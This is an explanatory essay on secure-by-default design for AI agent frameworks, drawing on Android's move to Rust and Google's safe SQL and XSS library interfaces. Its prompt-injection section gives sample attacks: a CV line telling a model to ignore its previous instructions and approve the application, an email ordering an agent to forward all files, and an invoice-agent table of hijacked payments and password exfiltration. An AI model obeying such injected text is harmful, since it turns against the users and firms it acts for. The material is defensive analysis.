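# Secure-by-default design for AI agent frameworks: what the move to memory-safe languages does and does not show

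## Memory safety, agent frameworks and the meaning of a default

An agent framework is software that runs a language model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out the calls it makes. These tools can let the model send email, run programs, query databases or move money. Secure-by-default design means shipping software with protections that apply unless someone deliberately switches them off. Its best-known success is the move to memory-safe programming languages. For decades programmers wrote operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which leave certain memory checks to the programmer. Languages such as Rust, Java and Go have those checks built in, and Android, Google's phone operating system, had far fewer memory-safety flaws once its developers wrote new code in such languages. Whether agent frameworks could benefit similarly depends on what the languages changed.

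### Reading past the end of a list

*Unrecoverable Errors with panic!*, a section of the Rust handbook *The Rust Programming Language*, describes what happens when a program asks for the hundredth number in a list of three. In C the result is undefined, and the program may return whatever is stored where the hundredth number would have been, even though that memory belongs to something else. An attacker who can influence the index can use this to read data the program should never have revealed. A Rust program checks the index against the length of the list and stops if the index is too large.

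Prossimo's *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* illustrates the danger with a service that stores many people's to-do lists. Asking for the eleventh item of a ten-item list may return the first item of a stranger's list, and changing the eleventh item may change the stranger's item. A related error occurs when a program deletes a list and later tries to read its first item, because that memory may now hold someone else's data. Memory-safe languages prevent programs from reading or writing memory they should not. Sometimes the program crashes instead, which Prossimo, a project that promotes such languages, considers better than letting users steal each other's data.

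Stray writes can let an attacker run code as well as corrupt data. Computers have kept program instructions and data in the same memory since the designs of the 1940s, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains. If a C program copies a user's text into a fixed space without checking its length, any excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can arrange the overflow so that the machine runs part of it as new instructions.

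Many careful C programmers write the length check by hand, but in a memory-safe language nobody has to remember it. According to Google's course on Rust, the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code whose index it can see is out of range. It inserts a check everywhere else, then removes the check wherever it can prove the access safe. In *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert announcing a guide written with the National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA called memory-safe languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for this class of flaw. The claim applies only to that class, and a Rust program can still make other errors, such as emailing the wrong customer.

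### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns that text into actions, and the same loop lies at the core of other agents:

1. The framework assembles a prompt, which holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, for example to add a diagram to a project's README file.
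2. The model receives the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it might request the shell tool with a command that prints the README.
3. The framework executes the call.
4. The framework appends the output, in this case the text of the file, to the prompt and queries the model again.

The loop runs until the model answers without requesting another tool, and one user request can set off hundreds of calls. Two features of it matter for security. The model never touches the machine directly: it asks, and the framework acts, so there is a point before every action at which ordinary code could refuse. And the prompt accumulates. Each new query in Codex contains the previous prompt in full, with the latest results added at the end, so a sentence that arrived in a file at the third step is normally still in front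 of the model at the thirtieth. (When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.)

### One channel for instructions and data

By the second pass through the loop, the prompt holds the user's request and the contents of a file somebody else may have written. Codex attaches a role to each item, ranking system messages above developer messages and developer messages above the user's. The model has learned to respect this ranking, but nothing in its workings enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model only predicts the next token, the small unit of text it works in, and that there is no "data" or "instructions" inside it. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to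 ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, the model may do so.

In prompt injection, text in the material a model reads gets it to act on someone else's instructions. This is far more serious in an agent than in a chatbot because the instructions can lead to a tool call. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an inbox where one email contains an order to forward all files to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the email's order in the same context.

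Engineers have dealt with similar problems before by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. The fix was a separate channel for the signals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, lists two comparable fixes in later systems. Processors can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that anything an attacker puts there cannot run. Databases accept prepared statements, which fix the command before taking the user's input and treat that input only as a value. Language models have no such separation, because trusted and untrusted text enter as a single stream of tokens.

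Training can narrow the gap. *SecPO* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which developers put untrusted material in its own message type and train the model on simulated attacks until it follows only the trusted part. How much this helps is hard to judge from the literature because the studies use different agents, attacks and measures of success. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that they show a partial reduction in risk but no general solution. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. This conjecture is unproven and extrapolates from a long run of broken defences, but a designer deciding today what a framework should permit would be unwise to assume it is wrong.

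Even a perfect separation would leave two difficulties. First, agents often need to follow instructions they find while working. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, imagine an agent asked to summarise an issue on a software project's tracker. The issue depends on a second one, which a good agent reads too. A tool's manual is also outside text that should change what the agent does. Second, an attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can carry out exactly the steps its user intended and still send a transfer to an attacker, if the account number came from a document the attacker wrote. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) extends this to false data that the model mistakes for trusted data, such as the fields an email tool generates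 itself. Some of the harm therefore comes through the facts an agent relies on, and a filter for suspicious commands would not detect it.

### Libraries and local agents

The phrase "agent framework" covers two kinds of product. LangChain and LlamaIndex are libraries that a programmer builds an application around, deciding what it can access. OpenClaw and Nanobot are complete programs that people install on their own computers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* that a local agent of the second kind runs with the full privileges of the user who starts it. It can access the shell, files, browser and stored passwords, and it has no internal boundaries to contain a fault in one of its parts.

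In a library, a protective default constrains a developer, who can read documentation and may have good reasons to override it. The default affects the public only through what that developer ships. In a local agent, it constrains the user, who often has no security training. In both cases, bugs in the framework's own code can undermine the default. Zhang and colleagues describe ordinary bugs, such as a permission check that runs after the action it should have guarded, which would defeat a well-chosen default without anyone tricking the model.

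### What a default is

A default is what a system does when the developer or user has configured nothing. Christodorescu and colleagues call a system secure by default if it arrives in a secure configuration and becomes insecure only when the user changes it. They say this matters because most users never change the configuration, so a bad default does widespread damage.

The older argument concerns designers' mistakes. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for controlling access to stored information. One, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A default-closed system denies every action until someone permits it, and a default-open system allows every action until someone restricts it. Designers of both will forget things.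 If they forget a permission, the system refuses something legitimate, a user complains and somebody fixes the list. If they forget a prohibition, the system allows something it should not, and normal use may never reveal it. This argument covers only omissions. A wrongly granted permission is as hard to notice as a missing prohibition, so a default-closed framework still needs care over what goes on its list.

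A second principle from the same paper, least privilege, holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly by the damage that accidents and errors can cause. That reasoning applies well to agents, which make errors even when no one is attacking them. Current practice often falls far short of the principle. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them.

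Protective defaults nearly always come with an escape hatch, a marked way to leave the protected behaviour. Rust has one because its compiler rejects some valid programs that it cannot confirm are safe, as *Unsafe Rust* in The Rust Programming Language explains. A programmer who knows that such code is safe can put it in a block marked "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. Agents have escape hatches too, such as settings that let them act without asking for approval. How often people use the escape hatch matters as much as whether it exists. Saltzer and Schroeder asked for protection so easy to use that people apply it routinely and correctly, a principle they called psychological acceptability. If a protection constantly interrupts their work, users will switch it off and leave it off, and the default will soon stop describing how the software runs.

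### An agent that handles invoices

An invented example helps compare the protections. A company uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads the suppliers' emails, runs a script that extracts the amounts from attached invoices, looks up each supplier in a vendor database, prepares the payments and sends replies. Suppose every permission is switched on, so that the script runs with a clerk's full privileges and an open network connection, the agent can edit the database as well as read it, and its bank login lets it release the payments it prepares.

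| Power | Harm through an attacker's text | Harm through the agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading email | A hidden line in one message steers the steps that follow | The agent takes a payment reminder for a second invoice |
| Running scripts | The agent runs a command that copies stored passwords to an outside server | The script fails on an odd file, and the agent deletes the folder while trying to repair it |
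| Using the vendor database | The agent replaces a supplier's bank account, and later payments follow the change | The agent confuses two suppliers with similar names |
| Making payments | An invoice shows the attacker's account number, and the agent pays it | The agent misreads a decimal comma and pays a hundred times the amount |
| Sending replies | The agent mails the vendor list to the attacker | The agent attaches one supplier's prices to a reply meant for another |

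The column on the right matters too. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) divides the dangers of agents into rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and it includes simple misreadings among the causes of rogue actions. For example, an agent asked to "email Mike" about a project may email the wrong Mike. The paper adds that, whatever the cause, the possible damage grows with the powers people have granted the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise argues that a rule that blocks an action before it happens works whether the cause was an attacker, an error or a model pursuing some aim of its own.

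A rule could allow the agent to pay only accounts already in the vendor database and prevent it from editing the database. This would stop the payment to the forged account number. It would also stop a payment if the agent mistyped a digit of the account number, unless the mistyped number belonged to another supplier. It would not stop the error caused by the misread decimal comma, because that payment goes to the right supplier in the wrong amount.

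The comparison with memory safety is weaker here. An index is either within the length of a list or outside it, and a compiler can insert the check without knowing what the program is for. A framework can check just as mechanically whether an account number appears in a database, but it cannot ship with a check for whether the company meant to pay this invoice in this amount. Agent frameworks can therefore make some harmful actions impossible by default but must leave others to judgement. How much of the harm falls into each group is an empirical question, as is whether changing framework defaults lowers the rate of harm, as changing languages did.

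## How moving new code to memory-safe languages reduced vulnerabilities

Most of the evidence that changing languages reduces vulnerabilities comes from Android. Around 2019 its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code, while leaving most of the existing C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and under 20% in 2025.

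### Android's record

Memory-safety flaws can fall as a share of all vulnerabilities because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. Google (2022) counted the vulnerabilities in Android's monthly security bulletins, which include flaws rated high or critical. A 2024 Google post continued the series, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) added the most recent share.

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (calculated) |
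|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | – | under 20% | – |

The last column follows from the two before it. Google projected the 2024 count from the 27 flaws in the bulletins up to September. The count rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many vulnerability reports.

Memory-safety flaws' share of all vulnerabilities fell partly because other vulnerabilities roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. That increase alone would have lowered the share to about 60%. But the number of memory-safety flaws also fell from 223 in 2019, by 62% in three years and 84% in five, so most of the drop in the share came from there being fewer of them.

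Memory-safety flaws were also the most dangerous kind. In 2022 they made up 36% of Android's vulnerabilities, but 86% of those rated critical and 89% of those an attacker could exploit remotely. Google suggests this is because they are so versatile. An attacker who takes over a process by corrupting its memory gains access to everything that process can reach, including ways to attack other processes. Bypassing a permission check usually gives access to one set of data or functions, and generally requires having code running on the phone already.

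Android reduced vulnerabilities without rewriting much of its existing code. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, a developer documentation page from the early years of the move to memory-safe languages, puts C, C++ and assembly at over 70% of the platform's code and calls rewriting all of it infeasible. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was memory-safe. Only about 21% of its new native code (low-level code written in C, C++ or Rust) was in Rust, so Java or Kotlin must have made up much of the new memory-safe code. In 2024, most of the codebase was still memory-unsafe.

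### Why old code becomes safer

Leaving old code alone works because people gradually find and fix the flaws in it, and code that nobody changes acquires no new ones. If every remaining flaw has the same chance of discovery in any given year, the number left falls exponentially. Code that starts with a vulnerability density of D₀ has, after t years, a density of

D(t) = D₀ · e^(−t/λ)

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. Lifetimes in Android and Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, suggest a λ of about 2.5 years. Five-year-old code then has e² ≈ 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, and half of any batch of flaws disappears in about 1.7 years (λ × ln 2).

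Google also gives a more cautious ratio of 3.4, based on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022). They collected 5,914 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, from 11 open-source C and C++ projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. They used each project's history to estimate the time between the change that introduced a flaw and the change that fixed it, and checked the method against 1,171 cases where others had already traced the flaw's origin. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, which gives a ratio of e^(5/4.1), or about 3.4. Project averages ranged from about 2 years for Chromium to 7 for OpenSSL. An exponential curve fitted the data well for lifetimes up to about 5,000 days, which covered 98% of the data.

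Both values of λ probably make old code look safer than it is, because the averages behind them include only known flaws and leave out any that have gone unnoticed for, say, fifteen years. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the objection that old code yields few vulnerabilities because nobody looks there. They doubt that people search old and even older code so differently, but the lifetimes of known flaws cannot show whether this doubt is justified.

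Codebase growth also distorts the figure. When a codebase doubles every six years, much of its code is young, so the flaws found in it tend to be young too. Correcting for this raises the measured average age of flaws from 2.5 years to about 3.5, and lowers the advantage of five-year-old code from 7.4 times to about 4.

A study with a different design supports the general pattern. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, followed the operating system OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for 9. Both became less vulnerable, although their new code was not necessarily safer.

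### Google's simulation

To see what decay implies for a growing product, Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and in which flaws last 2.5 years on average. In the simulation, developers take ten years to move new code to memory-safe languages, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They mostly change old code only to fix bugs. By the final year, the codebase contains more memory-unsafe code than it did at the start, but far fewer memory-safety flaws.

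Under these assumptions, code less than 2.5 years old makes up about 25% of the codebase before the transition begins but contains about 72% of the flaws. Making new code safe therefore removes the main source of flaws, while those in older code gradually disappear. The result depends on λ. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, the youngest quarter of the code contains only about 59% of the flaws, and the decline takes longer.

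Android's count fell faster than decay alone readily explains. If its developers had written no memory-unsafe code after 2019, and if the number of reported flaws tracks the number present, the 223 flaws of 2019 would have shrunk to about 30 by 2024 with λ at 2.5 years, or to 66 with λ at 4.1. The projected figure for 2024 was 36, even though programmers were still adding large amounts of C++ for much of that period. Either 2019 was an unusually bad year or something besides the languages reduced the count. Google itself raises the second possibility, saying that the real results were better than the simulated ones, potentially because of its parallel work on the old code.

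### One near-miss in five million lines

Comparing the languages directly avoids some of these difficulties. According to Vander Stoep, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code. It was in CrabbyAVIF, which decodes AVIF images, in a section written in unsafe Rust, which allows operations that the compiler cannot check for memory safety. The decoder could write past the end of a block of memory. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 8.1 out of 10 and reports that it could have let an attacker run code remotely.

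Google fixed the flaw before it reached a public release. Even if it had, Scudo, the part of Android that allocates memory to programs, would have protected many phones. Scudo places guard pages around large blocks of memory, and a program that writes into a guard page crashes. Vander Stoep says these pages made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped Google notice it.

One flaw in 5 million lines is a density of 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million lines. At that rate, 5 million lines would have contained about 5,000 flaws.

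An estimate based on a single flaw is uncertain, and the true rate could be higher if Google was lucky. Rare, independent events are usually modeled with a Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 for a count of one. Dividing by 5 million lines gives 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even the upper limit is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

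The choice of comparison adds more uncertainty than chance does. Google first published the C and C++ density for "many" components, giving media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payments) as examples. These process data from strangers and attract a lot of scrutiny, so the average for all of Android's C and C++ may well be lower. People have also had many years to find flaws in them, while the Rust code is young. If the Rust is two years old on average and its flaws last as long as those in C and C++, researchers would have found only 40 to 55% of them, and the factor of 900 would shrink to between 350 and 500. If typical C++ also had a tenth as many flaws per line as the components Google named, it would still have at least 35 times as many as Rust.

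Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines. If these blocks were as error-prone as Android's C and C++ code, they alone should have produced around 200 vulnerabilities.

In December 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, recorded another flaw, in the Rust version of Binder, the driver through which different parts of Android communicate. Two parts of the driver could change the same list at once. It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash* says the flaw only causes a crash, but the OSV entry also rates the possible harm to confidentiality and integrity as high. The driver belongs to the Linux kernel, so its code may not be among the 5 million lines. Counting the flaw raises the upper limit to about 1.4 flaws per million lines, still about 700 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

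The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on how hard people look. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that a Microsoft team using AI agents found memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, some of which ordinary safe code could trigger. Nobody has yet published a vulnerability density for Android's Rust code after such an intensive search, and the same tools would presumably also find more bugs in Android's C++ code.

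### Did the languages cause the decline?

Google's engineers chose which Android components to write in Rust rather than assigning languages at random, and a new component may have a cleaner design or more experienced authors than the C++ code around it. Google warned in 2022 that correlation does not necessarily mean causation and that other factors might have contributed to the drop in vulnerabilities.

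The most plausible rival explanation is the work Google was doing on its C and C++ code at the same time. It added the Scudo memory allocator and tools that catch memory errors on phones in use, and it did more fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Such work can raise the number of reported vulnerabilities at first, because it exposes old flaws, and lower it later. But Google says other projects adopted the same tools without a similar shift in their vulnerabilities.

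The projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied are a rough comparison group, since they remained largely in C and C++. The researchers found no evidence that developers on these projects were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time. Modern fuzzing tools came into wide use around 2016 but had no noticeable effect on how long memory flaws survived in Linux. This only partly supports Google's reply because, as the researchers note, many bugs that fuzzers find never receive a CVE, so some of the benefit would not show up in the study's data.

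Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 to 36, while other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 115. This difference is stronger evidence that the languages helped, because more careful engineers or less interest from bug hunters should have reduced all kinds of vulnerability. Hardening aimed at memory errors could produce the same pattern, but it could hardly explain the gap between new Rust and C++ code on the same phones. The languages' built-in checks also provide a known mechanism for the decline.

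The languages therefore very likely caused most of the difference in vulnerability density. Their contribution to the fall in Android's yearly count is less certain, because fixes and hardening in old code also reduced that count. Almost all of these figures come from Google, which has a stake in the result because it chose the strategy and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to make Rust easier to combine with C++.

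### Other organisations and the 2026 bulletins

Outside Google, adoption is easier to document than results. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk by former CISA adviser Jack Cable, mentions adoption at Microsoft and Amazon and in parts of the Linux kernel, but its detailed example is again Android. The Binder flaw was the first CVE for Rust code in the Linux kernel, and It's FOSS notes that it was announced alongside more than 150 CVEs for C code. That ratio is weak evidence about Rust's relative safety, because the kernel contains vastly more C than Rust.

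Android's vulnerability counts have become harder to interpret in 2026. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 fixes in an ordinary month. The November bulletin listed 216 vulnerabilities, 23 of them critical, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026). That is more than the roughly 150 that Google's figures imply for all of 2024, although the November list includes flaws in components from chipmakers such as Qualcomm, which Google's figures may leave out. The most prominent flaw is a memory error in a C++ file, FrameDecoder.cpp, that could let an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything. The chipmaker MediaTek also reported out-of-bounds writes in its modem code. Google is now extending Rust to several areas, including modems. Its *Bringing Rust to the Pixel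 Baseband* describes a Rust component in the Pixel 10's modem that reads responses from DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses.

More searching for flaws may explain part of the November jump. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures across all software doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July, as AI tools changed how people look for flaws. Neither report on Android's bulletins divides its total by type of flaw, so their figures cannot be added to the series in the table.

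Searching old code with AI tools could test the decay argument. If the tools uncover many long-hidden flaws in old C++, Android's count of memory-safety vulnerabilities could rise even as its developers write less C++. That would mean flaws last longer than the estimates of λ suggest, and that old code was less safe than the formula implied. It would weaken the case for writing new code in Rust only if similar searches found a comparable density of flaws in Rust code.

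### What memory-safe languages leave unsolved

The 70% of vulnerabilities that advocates often say memory-safe languages would prevent is an approximate figure for software written in memory-unsafe languages. Programs already written in Java or Python have few memory-safety flaws to remove. *The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, applies the figure to C and C++ code. Google wrote in 2022 that memory-safety flaws had accounted for more than 65% of vulnerabilities across products for more than a decade. According to AI Engineer, the 60 to 70% estimate that Cable cites depends on the mix of flaws in products built with memory-unsafe languages and is not a universal prevention rate.

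Logic errors, such as showing one customer another's invoice, can occur in any language. In Android's Java code, where memory-safety flaws are very rare, the remaining vulnerabilities are largely logic errors and generally less severe. Some people argue that safer languages also reduce logic errors because they are more expressive. In *Defining the memory safe problem*, Gaynor advocates moving away from memory-unsafe languages but writes that this claim does not yet have empirical support. Google's engineers roll back Rust changes less often than C++ changes, which may hint at fewer mistakes in general, but teams roll back changes for many reasons.

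A program written in a memory-safe language can crash where an unsafe one would have made a stray memory access, and an attacker who can trigger that crash may be able to take a service offline.

Gaynor's other example is the just-in-time compiler in a browser, which turns a web page's scripts into machine code while the page runs. Writing the compiler in Rust protects its own memory but does not stop it from producing faulty machine code that an attacker can exploit. Similarly, an agent framework written in Rust may keep its own memory safe while executing a model's harmful tool call exactly as written.

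## How safer library interfaces prevent injection flaws

Developers of an agent framework cannot change how their programming language behaves, but they decide what their own functions accept, so their closest precedent is a change to libraries. Google made such a change to prevent injection flaws, in which a program passes untrusted text to a component that interprets it as code. That component is a database in SQL injection and a visitor's browser in cross-site scripting (XSS), where the injected script runs with the visitor's access to the site.

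### A function that accepts any text

Suppose a website lets suppliers look up their invoices by name. The program builds a command in SQL, the language most databases use, by joining the name to some fixed text:

```
db.Query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = '" + name + "'")
```

A supplier who types `Acme` gets Acme's invoices. But someone who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quoted string early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's invoices.

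*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) calls a function like this a risky operation, meaning one that is safe only if some condition, its safety precondition, holds when it runs. For reading an item from a list, the index must lie within the list. For the database function, the command must contain no outside text that the database could read as code. The function does not check this, so the responsibility falls on its callers and spreads to the code that calls them. If a programmer puts the query inside a new function, `invoicesFor(name)`, and forty other places in the program call it, each of the forty must make sure the name is harmless.

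The usual advice is to use a prepared statement, with a placeholder in the command and the value sent separately as a bound parameter. This works wherever programmers follow it. But *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) points out that the requirement applies to every call to the query function, in every state the program can reach and for every possible input. One lapse is enough to break it, and reviewers of a large program will miss some. Even programmers who are concentrating on the problem make mistakes. In an experiment described in *Fighting Against XSS Attacks* (2018), programmers who used a security library to repair XSS flaws in a web application made three types of mistake that left flaws in place.

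### Moving the responsibility into the library

Safe Coding, the approach Kern describes, gives the responsibility to the library's authors. Applied to the database, it goes as follows:

1. Find the risky operation, here `db.Query`.
2. State its precondition precisely. "Safely constructed" is too vague to check. Kern's stricter version requires every piece of the command to be text that a developer controls, such as text written in the program's source code.
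3. Wrap the operation in a safe abstraction, a module that guarantees the precondition itself and leaves its callers nothing to get wrong.
4. Carry the precondition in a type. Types are the categories of value, such as number or text, that a compiler keeps track of. The new query function accepts only a type called `TrustedSqlString`, and the functions that create such values accept only constants from the source code.
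5. Forbid direct use of the risky operation everywhere else. An automatic check rejects code that calls `db.Query`, and its error message directs the programmer to the safe version.
6. Review the exceptions. Security experts keep a list of modules that may use the risky operation, and they read a whole module before adding it.

The invoice lookup then looks roughly like this:

```
q := TrustedSQL("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?")
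safeDB.Query(q, name)
```

The attacker's text now reaches the database as a value, so the database searches for a supplier named `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. A programmer who tries to join the name to the command, as before, gets an error instead of a working program.

The fourth step is necessary because the type records where a string came from, which the string itself does not. A command that a developer typed and one that a program assembled from an attacker's input can contain exactly the same characters, so inspecting the characters cannot tell them apart.

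A programmer could still defeat an interface that accepts only text built from constants by rebuilding an attacker's text, character by character, out of constants. Kern says this has not been a significant problem at Google because such code looks so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. Safe Coding protects well-intentioned developers from their own mistakes, and Kern does not recommend relying on it where developers may be hostile.

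### Google's results

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a 2024 article by Kern, reports that in about 2014 Google was finding tens of XSS flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. By 2025, hundreds of applications built on Google's hardened frameworks together averaged less than one XSS report a year, and hundreds that used its safe database interfaces had gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection flaw. The 2024 article gives a slightly higher figure for the remaining XSS flaws, in the low single digits, and attributes some of the risk to old components that Google had exempted. All these figures are summaries without yearly counts, and they come from the company that built the tools, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a fall this large.

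Wang, Bangert and Kern (2021), in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, give more detail on one part of this work. They dealt with XSS in JavaScript, the language of scripts that run in the browser, where dozens of built-in functions can turn text into running code. Google's compiler rejects direct use of these functions. Developers use hardened versions that accept only six special types, and there are four ways to make a value of such a type:

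- write it as a constant in the source code
- pass outside text through a sanitizer, which strips out anything that could run
- insert the text into a template that neutralizes it
- convert it by hand, with an expert's approval

Google made the checks mandatory for all its JavaScript in early 2018 but automatically exempted existing code, so the change began with new code, as Android's move to Rust did.

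One product had 10 XSS flaws of this kind in the year before its team adopted the hardened functions, 2 in the year of the change and 1 in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur by chance about once in 85 times. But this team was one of the strictest at Google about secure coding and may have improved in other ways too, which could also explain the drop.

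The company-wide pattern is more persuasive. These flaws made up a falling share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. A growing share of the remaining flaws came from exempted old code, even though the amount of that code was shrinking. If developers had only become more careful, or bug hunters less interested, the flaws would not obviously have shifted towards old code.

The burden on developers was modest. By the end of 2020, Google exempted less than 1% of its more than a million JavaScript files from any of the checks. In the early months of the rollout, its tens of thousands of web developers made fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Google's circumstances helped. Its developers share one code repository and one set of build tools, and someone must review every change, so a few experts can oversee everyone's work.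 People who download an agent framework from the internet have no such shared oversight.

A later system, Trusted Types, moves the check into the browser, where it also catches code that the compiler missed. Kotowicz (2021), in *Trusted Types*, reports that Google had moved 130 services to it and had seen no XSS of this kind in them. Kotowicz also reviewed flaws that had escaped Google's earlier checks and estimated that the system would have prevented at least 61% of them. Many of the rest came from bugs in sanitizers, which meant that the safe abstraction was itself faulty and exposed every application that relied on it.

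The system also worked outside Google. The developers of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, found 108 violations of the new rules in nearly a million lines of code, and three quarters were trivial to fix.

### How firmly a default holds

Studies from outside Google help show which kinds of protection work. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) classifies the protections in web frameworks by what a developer would have to do, or forget to do, to end up without them.

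| Protection | How an application ends up unprotected |
|---|---|
| Always on | The developer stops using the framework |
| Opt-out | The developer switches the protection off |
| Opt-in | The developer never switches it on |
| Manual | The developer forgets to call a protective function in one place |

Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of the same small social website, each built in 30 hours by a different professional team. Three teams used Java, three Perl and three PHP. All three languages are memory-safe, and the choice among them had no clear overall relationship with the number of vulnerabilities. The framework's protections mattered more. The seven teams whose frameworks could manage login sessions automatically did so securely, and the two without such support did not. Manual protection did poorly. For 30 of the 91 vulnerabilities, the developers had used the right protective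 function correctly elsewhere in the same program. Opt-in protection had mixed results, since several teams never switched on the secure password storage that their frameworks offered. Because the study covered nine programs and ran 19 statistical tests, Finifter and Wagner call even their strongest results suggestive.

*Behind the Curtain* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, reached a similar conclusion after analysing about 1,200 open-source applications built with Django and Flask, two popular web frameworks. Among other things, it examined cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send a request, such as a money transfer, to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login cookie, so the request looks genuine. Django protects every page against this by default, while the usual add-on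 for Flask protects only forms that developers build in a particular way.

Developers left a sensitive page exposed in 10% of the applications where they had switched the protection off for some pages (27 of 266), compared with 39% of those where they had switched it on for some pages (48 of 122). The comparison leaves out applications that protected everything and those that protected nothing. About 8% of the Django applications protected nothing, which means their developers had given up the default altogether. Developers also choose their own framework, so some of the difference may reflect who picks Django. Still, Bozzolan and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. A Django developer has to mark a page as exempt and so knows that it is unprotected, whereas a Flask developer can overlook an unprotected page.

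Their study also found that one of Django's defaults backfired. Both frameworks need a secret key, which Flask uses to sign login cookies. Django generates a strong key automatically but writes it into a settings file, which developers often publish with their code. As a result, 41% of the Django applications always used a key that anyone could read in the source code, compared with 20% of the Flask applications, whose developers have to create their own. The published Flask keys, however, were more often too short. Similarly, the second most popular library for storing passwords shipped with a default setting weaker than experts recommend, which weakened the applications that kept it.

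Many frameworks have left protection to the developer. Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino (2021), in *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, looked at defences against request forgery in 44 popular web frameworks. Eleven had a defence on by default, 17 had one that developers had to enable and 16 had none built in.

In 2016 Chrome began to let sites mark their cookies so that the browser would not attach them to requests from other sites. According to *The State of the SameSite* (Khodayari and Pellegrino, 2022), only about 19% of the 500,000 most popular sites had set any such policy by March 2021. But in July 2020 Chrome had begun applying a moderate restriction, called Lax, to every unmarked cookie, so most sites gained some protection without doing anything.

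The change broke about 19% of the functions that relied on requests between sites and had no cookie policy of their own, mostly advertising. Lax still allows cookies on the kind of request a browser makes when someone follows a link, and about 10% of the requests that changed something on the 1,000 most popular sites were of this kind. The article *Cross-Site Request Forgery* adds that a company's old marketing blog can count as the "same site" as its main application, although the blog may be much easier to attack. Six of 25 web frameworks undid the new default by setting cookies to the unrestricted policy unless developers configured them otherwise.

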